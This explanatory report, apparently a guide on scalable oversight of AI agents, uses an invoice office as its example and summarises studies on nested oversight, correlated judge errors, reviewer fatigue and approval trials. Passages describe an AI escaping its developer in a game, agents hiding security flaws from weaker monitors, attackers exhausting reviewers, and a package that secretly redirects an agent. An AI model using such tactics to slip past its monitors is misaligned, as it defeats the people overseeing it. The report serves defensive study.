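The researchers took each model's general score from a public website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They then had the models play four games and gave each model separate scores for overseeing and for resisting oversight. The same 400-point gap in general ability can therefore lead to different results in different games.

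| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

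These figures are also extrapolations, because the general scores of the models tested, which date from early 2025 or before, spanned only 274 points. The opponents were also trying to defeat the overseer, whereas most harmful payments in an ordinary office are probably honest mistakes. The study is good evidence that the overseer's success depends heavily on the task and tends to fall as the gap widens, but its percentages shouldn't be used to estimate what share of harmful payments a reviewer would catch.

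The effect of greater ability also differed between the games. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not win more often. In Backdoor Code, more capable models produced a working backdoor more often, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. It therefore seems worth paying for a capable reviewer. A company that uses a cheap model to review the work of expensive agents creates an avoidable capability gap.

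### Why the best number of levels is finite

Several small gaps in capability between a reviewer and the model it checks can be easier to manage than one large gap. In nested oversight, people start with a weak model they trust and use it to check a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger model passes, they trust it to check the next, and so on. Every check has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is found by multiplying the chances of success at each step.

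For example, suppose the strongest model is 400 points more capable than the one people already trust. Suppose also that overseeing is easier than resisting oversight, so an overseer beats an equally capable opponent ten times in eleven, which is equivalent to a 400-point advantage. With one level of oversight, this advantage cancels the gap, and the overseer succeeds half the time. With two levels, each overseer faces a gap of only 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 0.76 × 0.76 = 58% of the time.

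| Levels | Gap at each level | Success at each level | Success at every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 40 | 89% | 31% |

Two levels work best here. Each added level makes the individual checks easier but adds another check that can fail. Even with no gap, every level would fail one time in eleven, so ten levels would all succeed only 39% of the time.

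Engels and colleagues calculated that one level is best if extra ability helps both sides equally and the overseer has no head start. As the head start grows, the best number of levels for a 400-point gap approaches 2.3, which in practice means two. The success rates in the table of games already assume the best number of levels for each game, so adding levels would not raise them.

Engels and colleagues warn that real levels may affect one another, so the true chance of success could be higher or lower than this multiplication gives.

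### Reviewers that miss the same actions

Two reviewers who read the same payment are different from two levels of nested oversight, because either reviewer can stop the payment. Whether the second reviewer helps depends on how often both miss the same thing. If each misses a share q of harmful actions and their errors have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

q² + r × q × (1 − q).

*SynthAVE* (2026) measured this correlation among 21 AI judges of product labels for online shops. The correlation averaged 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The table shows what those correlations would mean in the invoice office if each reviewer caught 80% of harmful actions.

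| Reviewers | Harmful actions missed per day |
|---|---|
| One | 2.0 |
| Two from the same family | 1.2 |
| Two from different families | 0.9 |
| Two with unrelated errors | 0.4 |

A second reviewer helps in every case, but much less than it would if the reviewers' errors were unrelated.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the average correlation into the number of independent votes that a panel is worth. For k judges,

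effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Many of the items were ambiguous, but even on those where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 votes.

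Choosing models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. In Kohli's main test, models' errors were only slightly more alike within a family than between families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families. The difference was much larger in *SynthAVE*, which suggests that the benefit of mixing families depends on the task. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

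A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single reviewer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so they could outvote the ones that were right. The best judge also matched or beat the panel in Kohli's tests, although the panel in *SynthAVE* beat every individual judge. If the invoice office uses several reviewers, one objection should be enough to hold a large payment, even though this will produce more false alarms.

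A reviewer may also share errors with the agents it reviews. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without access to the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% correct compared with 41%.

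Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so a company should measure how much mistakes overlap among the models it plans to use. Replacing a reviewer with a more accurate one won't necessarily reduce that overlap.

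### People who lean towards the AI's answer

The manager is supposed to catch what the AI reviewers miss, but may be influenced by their verdicts. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question an AI model that was right 75% of the time when asked directly, and they knew it was usually but not always right. They were right 55% of the time before talking to it and 71% afterwards, but would have done better still by accepting all its answers.

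Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the AI was wrong but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall.

In a second experiment, 106 people spent about 20 minutes per question checking an AI's answers online. Half of them received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the group without them scored 74%, while the AI's own answers were again right 75% of the time. Both groups were more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

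The participants weren't experts and the AI models were from 2023, so an experienced accounts manager might do better. But the results are a problem for debate, which relies on people answering the small questions correctly. Asking more people won't help if they share the same bias.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They concluded that part of the benefit probably came from people knowing things the AI didn't. The manager may therefore add most on payments where they have such knowledge, for example from a phone call with the supplier that nobody wrote down.

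### Correcting for what the human wrongly believed

Like careless approvals, mistaken ratings can teach models the wrong behaviour. In an early experiment, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but viewers thought it had grasped the ball and gave it a good rating, which rewarded the robot for the wrong behaviour.

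In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting a viewer's rating as a judgment of what the viewer believed had happened. If the viewer thought the hand had grasped the ball, the good rating is evidence that they value grasping.

The invoice office could apply the same idea to the manager's ratings of three payments.

| Payment | New account that nobody phoned about? | Did the manager notice? | Rating |
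|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | – | +5 |
| B | Yes | No | +5 |
| C | Yes | Yes | −20 |

Payment A shows that an ordinary payment is worth +5. An AI that takes the ratings at face value would treat B and C as two opinions about the same kind of payment, average them to −7.5, and conclude that an unchecked account makes a payment 12.5 points worse. But the manager gave B a good rating only because they hadn't noticed the account. An AI that knew this would learn from C alone that an unchecked account makes a payment 25 points worse.

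If the ratings included only A and B, an AI that knew about the manager's mistake could tell that B revealed nothing about unchecked accounts, but it would have no evidence of how bad they were. Lang and Forré show this with a security flaw in a piece of code. If the evaluator never notices such a flaw, their ratings are consistent even with wanting more such flaws. Adding one example in which the evaluator notices the flaw removes the ambiguity.

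This work is theoretical, and in practice it is hard to know what a person believed. Lang and Forré suggest that AI models could help represent those beliefs, but an AI's guess about what the manager overlooked could be wrong. A simpler partial solution is for the office to save what was on the manager's screen and ask for a one-line reason with each important approval. If the manager writes "usual supplier, usual account" about a payment to a new account, nobody should use that approval as evidence that new accounts are acceptable.

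### Choosing the levels, the models and the verdicts to check

Most companies should start with one level of AI review between the agents and the manager. A second level is worth adding only if it stops harmful actions that the first misses, without raising more false alarms than the manager can handle. Nested oversight is mainly useful to developers who need to decide whether to trust a model that people can't test directly. An ordinary company can usually avoid a large capability gap by choosing a reviewer about as capable as its agents.

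**Which models.** The office should test possible reviewers on past actions whose outcomes it knows, especially harmful ones that its own agents took. The most accurate reviewer overall may be a poor choice if it misses the same problems as the agents. Overlap also matters when the office pairs two reviewers. Suppose it has records of 50 harmful actions. Reviewer A misses 10. Reviewer B misses 12, including 9 that A misses, and Reviewer C misses 15, including only 4 that A misses. C is the better partner for A, even though it is the weakest reviewer alone, because A and C together miss 4 actions while A and B together miss 9.

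**Which verdicts the human checks.** The manager should see disagreements between reviewers and any decision that must stay with a human whatever the reviewers conclude. In Kohli's main test, the judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, which contained about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. The other 29 were on items where all nine judges agreed. The manager should also check a random sample of the payments that every reviewer approved, because only those can reveal mistakes all the reviewers share.

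Showing the manager a precise objection saves time, but knowing which answer the AI favours can bias their judgement. The office can keep most of the time saved and reduce the bias by turning the objection into a neutral question. The manager would see "Does this account number match the one in the contract?" along with both documents, and would see the reviewers' conclusion only after answering.

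## Choosing which decisions reach the human

A manager who spends a full eight-hour day reviewing actions has nearly ten minutes for each of 50 actions, but less than one minute for each of 500. AI reviewers can reduce the number that reach the manager, but the office still has to decide which actions the manager should review, how many, and at what points in the work.

### More output than anyone can read

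Agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical staff there would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the study's figures by department.

| Department | Hours needed to read a week of agent output |
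|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer would need more than the 168 hours in a week to read it all. The finance staff, whose work is closest to the invoice office's, would need more than a full working week just to read, and checking a payment takes longer than reading about it.

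Employees have responded by spending more time managing agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. Some employees have tried using one agent to sort other agents' requests, because agents are bad at signalling urgency. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

Hochstein also notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. In the invoice office, it often won't matter. If an invoice is due on Friday, making a subagent wait until the afternoon for an answer does almost no harm, so the office shouldn't shorten reviews just to reduce waiting.

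### Why escalating everything can be less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when the reviewer gets tired. A guard, meaning software that checks an agent's proposed actions, gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100. It escalates actions that score at or above a threshold and lets the rest run. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews. After that, at review number ℓ,

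chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C),

but never less than 0.2. With a capacity of C = 25, the reviewer is perfect up to the 25th review, catches 60% at the 45th and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this model to 125 possible actions by coding agents, deliberately including many hard cases. Of the 125 actions, 83 needed approval or should have been blocked. If the guard escalates too little, dangerous actions run without review, but escalating too much tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions.

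| Reviews before fatigue starts | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises and then falls as the share of actions escalated to the human grows. An engineer who assumed a perfect reviewer would miss the point where further escalation reduces safety. When Turan counted a missed forbidden action as 50 times worse than a false alarm and left out reviewer fatigue, the best policy under that weighting was to escalate almost everything.

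The simulation involved no people, and the shape of its results follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Turan chose how quickly they tire, and one person labelled the actions as safe or dangerous. Those labels are debatable. When an AI model labelled the actions in three different roles, it called 87 safe as a "pragmatic" reviewer and only 45 as a "cautious" one. A company should therefore measure how its own reviewers' catch rate changes with their workload, rather than copy the 64%.

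The results also depended on the model that scored the risks. With Claude Haiku, the policy with the lowest loss was to escalate everything, while the stronger Claude Sonnet could safely let a few actions through. Turan also measured the error rate among the actions each model let through, averaged over different thresholds. It was 0.351 for Sonnet and 0.373 for Haiku, and disagreement about the labels might explain a difference that small.

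An attacker can exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25, a guard that escalated 88% of harmless actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that escalated 26%, the reviewer did not tire until there had been about 100. A fraudster could try this on the invoice office by sending dozens of trivial queries on the morning of a fake request to change a bank account. If fatigue builds up during the day, the manager should also read the riskiest items first.

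### Fifty well-chosen reviews

The invoice office can compare the effects of selection and volume with an invented catch rate for n reviews a day:

catch rate = 0.9 × exp(−n/100).

A random sample of n actions contains n/100 harmful ones on average, because 1% of all actions are harmful. The last two rows of the table assume that ranking actions by risk score puts eight of the day's ten harmful actions in the top 50 and nine in the top 100.

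| Reviews a day | Selection | Harmful actions in the pile | Catch rate | Caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Random | 0.5 | 55% | 0.27 |
| 100 | Random | 1 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 500 | Random | 5 | 0.6% | 0.03 |
| 50 | Risk score | 8 | 55% | 4.4 |
| 100 | Risk score | 9 | 33% | 3.0 |

With randomly selected decisions, the manager does best by reviewing 100, which catches one harmful action every three days. A manager who reviews 500 catches less than a tenth as many. By using the risk score to select decisions, the manager catches 13 times as many harmful actions as with 100 random reviews, while reviewing only 50.

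Extending the selected pile from 50 to 100 actions brings in a ninth harmful action but reduces the number caught, because the manager pays less attention to each action. At 50 reviews, each extra review lowers the catch rate by about 1% of its value. Since the pile already contains eight harmful actions, the next action is worth adding only if it has more than about an 8% chance of being harmful. Of the 950 actions left out, only two (0.2%) are harmful.

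The exact numbers depend on how quickly the manager tires, but selection remains valuable if the manager tires more slowly. With exp(−n/500) in the formula, the best size for a random sample would be 500 actions, and the manager would catch 1.7 harmful ones a day. With the 50 selected actions, the manager would catch 6.5.

### Ways to choose, and how they fail

**Stakes and reversibility.** A large loss that nobody can undo deserves more attention than a small one that somebody can. The office can estimate what a minute of review is worth:

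value per minute = chance of harm × loss × chance that review prevents it ÷ minutes needed.

| Action | Chance of harm | Loss | Chance that review prevents it | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 payment to a new account | 2% | $20,000 | 90% | 10 | $36.00 |
| Blunt email to a supplier | 30% | $50 | 50% | 1 | $7.50 |
| Possible duplicate of a $400 invoice | 5% | $400 | 60% | 2 | $6.00 |

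The human should review the payment first, even though the email is the most likely to go wrong. If the bank could recover nine-tenths of a misdirected payment, the value of reviewing the payment would fall to $3.60 a minute, the lowest of the three.

Selecting decisions by their stakes fails when the dollar amount understates the possible damage. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, but it can redirect every later payment. A fraudster who learns that the manager checks payments above $5,000 can send invoices for $4,900.

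**The AI's uncertainty.** AI models tend to make more mistakes when they are less certain. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) found this for a reward model that compared pairs of answers, and proposes sending the uncertain pairs to a stronger AI judge. The office could likewise send the manager any payments the AI is unsure about. However, an AI can be sure and wrong, or very unsure about a choice that hardly matters, such as which of two due invoices to pay first.

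**Novelty.** A new supplier, currency or kind of request is worth a human's attention because nobody has tested the agents on it. The reward model in that study was also more uncertain, and could be much less accurate, on unfamiliar data. But novelty is a poor way to catch harm that looks routine, such as a duplicate of an invoice the office has already paid. And if the company buys another firm, all of that firm's suppliers are new on the same day and the queue overflows.

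An action that AI reviewers disagree about is worth a human's attention, but disagreements can be too common to be a useful filter. The judges in Kohli's test disagreed on about two-thirds of the items, and a manager couldn't carefully read that share of the day's actions. Reviewing only disputed actions would also miss the mistakes that all the reviewers share.

### When the AI is confidently wrong

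A fraudster might copy a regular supplier's template, refer to a real order and change only the account number. If the agents don't compare account numbers, they may rate the payment as safe, familiar and undisputed. Uncertainty, novelty and disagreement would then all fail to send the payment to a human, because each depends on an AI noticing something unusual.

Suppose the AI rates 900 of the day's 1,000 actions as 99.9% likely to be safe. That implies about one harmful action among the 900, but there are actually four. A manager who starts with the actions the AI is least certain about would have to read the other 100 before reaching any of the four, however well those 100 were ordered.

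The office can partly protect itself with rules that ignore the AI's confidence, such as phoning the supplier about every changed account. It can also reserve some reviews for actions picked at random. Picking ten a day from the 900 would show the manager a harmful action about once every 22 working days. These random reviews stop very little harm directly, but over time they can show that the AI is overconfident. With 50 reviews a day, the manager might set aside ten for random picks, deal with the decisions that always need a human, and use the rest on the actions with the highest value per minute.

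### Letting the AI decide when to ask

*The Oversight Game* extends the single choice in the off-switch game to a long series of actions. At each step, an already trained agent proposes an action. A control layer around the agent then chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust or check.

| | Human trusts | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| **AI acts** | Proposal goes ahead | Proposal goes ahead |
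| **AI asks** | Proposal goes ahead | Human can keep, replace or stop it |

In the main version, both sides receive the same score and lose points for an unsafe action, for asking and for checking. In one experiment, the penalty was 50 points for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and checking. If a check always prevents the harm, asking and checking are worth the combined 0.2-point penalty whenever the chance of harm is above 0.4%. An AI in the invoice office that couldn't tell good actions from bad would therefore ask about all 1,000 actions, since each has a 1% chance of being harmful. The penalty for asking has to reflect how little attention the manager has.

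The paper also proves a guarantee for a broader class of games, in which the human and the AI needn't have identical scores. Each side's total value must consist of a shared part and a part that its own choices can't affect. If the AI gains by acting instead of asking, the shared part must have grown. The human receives the same gain, so the human can't end up worse off as long as the rest of the human's value doesn't fall when the AI asks less. That condition may fail in an office where answering questions keeps the manager familiar with the work.

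A second result covers games in which both sides get the same score. If the two sides can avoid every unsafe action, one of the ways to do so needs the least oversight. Neither side can reduce that oversight by changing only its own behaviour without giving up safety.

The researchers first tested the idea on a simulated agent crossing a grid. They put lava on the paths it had learned to use, and a simulated human could correct it only by choosing a safe move at random. As the agent and the simulated human learned, unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the share of steps where the human intervened fell from about half to 28.2%.

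Another experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools such as email and payment services. In one, the user tells the assistant to place a first trade without saying what to buy or how much. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones.

These are good results for learning when to ask, but a second language model played the human. The designers had also marked which points were risky and penalised mistakes there during training, and an invoice office has no such list. Most importantly, the human in this game can't intervene unless the AI asks. The researchers left out that power to study the AI's incentives, but without it, an AI that is confidently wrong carries on. The manager should be able to inspect and stop any action, whether or not an agent asks.

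### Adjusting caution from results

Nobody knows in advance how cautious the agents should be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes adjusting the agents' caution after each outcome. The method uses conformal decision theory and has four steps.

1. The agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each one is. One of them is a safe fallback, such as waiting for the manager.
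2. Several AI overseers score the same actions. Each action receives a penalty equal to the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the fallback.
3. The system picks the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty, where λ is the level of caution.
4. Once the result is known, λ changes by η × (loss − α). The loss is 1 for a harmful result and 0 for a safe one, α is the target rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment.

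With a target of 5% and η = 0.3, one harmful result raises λ by 0.285, and each safe result lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe results to cancel one harmful result, so λ has no net change when one result in 20 is harmful, which is the 5% target.

Overman and Bayati prove that after N actions, the average loss is at most

α + ((λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1) / N,

where λ_safe is a level of caution at which the system always chooses the fallback. If λ_safe is 3 and λ starts at 0, the rate of harm could exceed the target by up to 11 percentage points after 100 actions, but by only 1.1 points after 1,000. The proof makes no assumption about which situations come up, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

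The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it had instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten overseers running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each saw the proposed change and four random files. The fallback was the least thorough solution, which was never sabotaged.

| Policy | Sabotaged solutions accepted | Problems solved |
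|---|---|---|
| Always choose the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always choose the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The harm stayed close to the target, but the overseers contributed little to that. If the system had ignored them and chosen at random, using the most thorough solution one time in eleven and the fallback otherwise, it would also have accepted about 5% sabotaged solutions and solved about 13.5% of problems, compared with 14.3% for the actual method. Meeting a target for harm therefore doesn't show that the overseers can tell good work from bad.

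If the overseers give a harmful action nearly the same scores as the fallback, the action's penalty is close to zero, and the system will block it only at an extreme level of caution. At that level, the system also rejects most useful actions. If the scores are identical, no level of caution will block the harmful action.

The method also needs somebody to find out what happened. The guarantee still holds when results arrive late, with a somewhat larger margin, but an overpayment that nobody ever discovers counts as a safe result and makes the agents less cautious. The target also needs to be chosen carefully, because only 1% of the invoice office's actions are harmful to begin with, and a 5% target would let the system drop all caution. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes because it controls an average rate.

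The proof assumes that the fallback never causes harm, but here the fallback is the manager, who approves bad payments when overloaded. The system would respond to those losses by sending the manager even more to review. The office therefore needs a separate limit on the manager's queue, and actions above that limit should wait.

### When to look during a long task

Some work is one long task in which each stage builds on the last. If the orchestrator spends a month designing a new payment process, the manager might be able to review it only three times. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) calculates when those reviews should happen.

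In one model, the agent's work drifts further from what the human wants with every stage since the last review. A review corrects part of the error in the work so far and guides the stages that follow. Later reviews take more effort because there is more to read. If reading took no effort, the gaps before the reviews should differ by at most one stage. When later reviews take more effort, each gap should be at least as long as the one before it, so the reviews are closer together at the start.

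For a simple version of the model, Luo and Ding give a procedure that finds the best schedule. It starts with a review after each of the first K stages, where K is the number of reviews available. It then adds the remaining stages one at a time, each to the gap where it raises the total cost least. For a gap of d stages with m reviews still to come, adding a stage costs

κ × (d + 1) + η × m,

where κ is the share of the error that a review leaves in place, and η now stands for the cost of reading one more stage relative to the growth in error. Adding a stage after the final review costs d + 1, because nobody will correct it. With ten stages, three reviews and κ = 0.8, the procedure gives these schedules:

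| Reading cost, η | Review after stages |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2, 5 and 8 |
| 1 | 1, 3 and 6 |
| 6 | 1, 2 and 3 |

Luo and Ding tested these schedules and others with an agent that wrote the related-work sections of 40 scientific papers and built ten web pages. An AI judge scored the results from 1 to 10. Luo and Ding measured how much reading each schedule required by the length of the drafts in tokens (pieces of words) for the papers, and by the sum of the stage numbers for the web pages.

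| Review after stages | Paper score | Paper reading cost | Web page score | Web page reading cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

For the papers, review timing barely affected quality, but early reviews required much less reading. For the web pages, three late reviews required the most reading and produced worse results than most other schedules. An AI model played the human here too, and the sample had only ten web pages, so the evidence that early review reduces reading is stronger than the evidence that it improves quality.

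The principle suits a plan or a report, which the agent can revise after each review, but not a stream of separate payments, where an early review can't undo a later transfer. It also depends on the manager rereading the whole draft each time. A manager who reads only the new part has less reason to favour early reviews. If the task ends with something irreversible, such as switching on the new payment process, the manager should save one review for just before that step.

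### Choosing which training labels people write

Developers have the same problem when they collect preference labels to train a model. Each label records which of two answers is better. An AI can write most of the labels cheaply, leaving people to write the rest.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start by having a language model label every pair of answers, then train a reward model on those labels. A label is probably right if the reward model scores the chosen answer much higher than the rejected one, but may be wrong if the scores are close or reversed. People label a selection of the doubtful pairs, while the system automatically flips the labels where the scores are most strongly reversed. They then train a new reward model and repeat the process. On two datasets, this matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels.

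The approach has the same weakness as selecting payments by uncertainty. If the language model consistently makes one kind of mistake, the reward model can learn the mistake as a pattern and treat those labels as reliable. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the confident labels, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data. A sample that small may reveal a broad misunderstanding of what people want but could easily miss a narrow one.

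*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two uncertainty thresholds to decide whether a fast language model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert labels each item. The method reduced labelling costs by 78.51%. It sets the thresholds so that, with high probability, the overall error rate stays below a chosen limit. The limit applies to the average, however, so a rare kind of item could still have many wrong labels.

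When human labels are scarce, choosing the most informative comparisons also helps. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that this produced more diverse and better labels. Simply collecting more data may achieve little. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, a few percent of the final data, and an automatic process selected tens of millions more. With this data, the model improved steadily, and the largest gains came in the automatic stage.

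These savings don't transfer directly to live decisions. A model learns from thousands of labels, so the correct ones can outweigh a wrong one, but a wrong payment sends money to the wrong account. The success of 6–7% human labelling therefore doesn't mean that a manager can safely review only 6–7% of payments.

The manager's reviews are also training data for the office's risk score. If an engineer retrains the score only on the actions it sent to the manager, the score can't learn from harmful actions it rated as safe. The ten random picks from the 900 confident actions help correct this, but only if the engineer gives them enough weight. Each pick represents 90 actions, so a harmful payment among them should count 90 times as much as one from a group the manager reviewed in full.

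## Checking that human review changes anything

Sending the right 50 actions to the manager helps only if the manager stops the harmful ones. The examples so far have used invented catch rates. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a measured catch rate of 13.6% for people approving a coding agent's commands.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained how one person can keep the right to decide while somebody else does the deciding. They call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a principal and a subordinate both look into possible projects. A principal who learns enough picks the project they prefer. If only the subordinate learns enough, the subordinate proposes a favourite and the principal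 approves it, because a blind choice could be disastrous and the proposal is probably better than nothing. If p is the chance that the principal is informed and s is the chance that the subordinate is, the subordinate has real authority in a share of cases equal to

(1 − p) × s.

Suppose the manager has time to understand 5% of the day's 1,000 actions, while the agents have the relevant facts about all of them. The agents then effectively decide the other 95%, although the manager may refuse any action. If the number of actions doubles and the manager's hours stay the same, the agents' share rises to 97.5% without anyone changing the rules. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, count this kind of saturated oversight among the failures that concern AI safety researchers.

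Aghion and Tirole argued that an overloaded boss can help a company, because subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when the boss is less likely to overrule them. That benefit probably doesn't carry over to AI agents, which don't need the prospect of getting their way to work hard. Uninformed approval also does little harm when the boss and the subordinate want nearly the same thing, but a company can't assume its agents share its goals without testing them.

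An experiment can show who has real authority, but approval records won't, since an informed manager and an overloaded one both approve most of what the agents propose. The office can put a bad payment in front of the manager and see whether the manager stops it, or change the AI's recommendation and see whether the manager's decision changes too. Of two trials published in 2026, one used the first method and the other used the second.

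### One dangerous command per tester

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it shows the user a permission prompt before it runs a command, and the user approves or refuses. In auto mode, a classifier (an AI that sorts actions into safe and risky) makes that decision. Anthropic compared the two modes before making auto mode the default on most of its plans in August 2026.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment set up for that purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The classifier then judged the same commands.

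The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them stopped a command, which is enough to calculate how often both or neither did.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row shows that the testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or 5%. They stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. The testers and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, and requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

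Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people, and those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful to begin with. Still, the decline is in the direction that Turan's simulation assumed, although the simulated reviewer started out perfect and these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

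The files didn't belong to the testers, who faced no consequences for a wrong approval. A manager who has to explain a missing $20,000 would probably look harder. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. So 13.6% is a poor estimate of what an accounts manager would catch. But the trial does show that a company can have a human approve every action and still have almost no protection, even when the danger is clearly visible on the screen.

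It is also weaker evidence for the classifier than the headline suggests. The figures don't include false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The commands were "clearly dangerous", the kind the classifier exists to block. It missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research wrote specifically to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

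Anthropic also found a gap in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The developer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant approvals, but notes that it still misses 11% and wants more independent confirmation. It might miss, for example, a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a second package before running the tests. The second package then secretly copies the user's data. Willison would rather run agents without access to anything they could damage. The invoice office can't go that far because it has to pay invoices, but it can withhold the payment tool from the subagent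 that reads suppliers' emails.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic plausibly infers that many of them click without reading, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove it. In the invoice office, a perfect manager would approve 99% of actions, because 99% are harmless. A manager who refuses 3% of harmless actions and catches 13.6% of harmful ones would approve 96.9%, and so would look stricter than the perfect manager despite being worse at the job.

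Users' settings are better evidence. They show that many users had given up even their formal authority over commands. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

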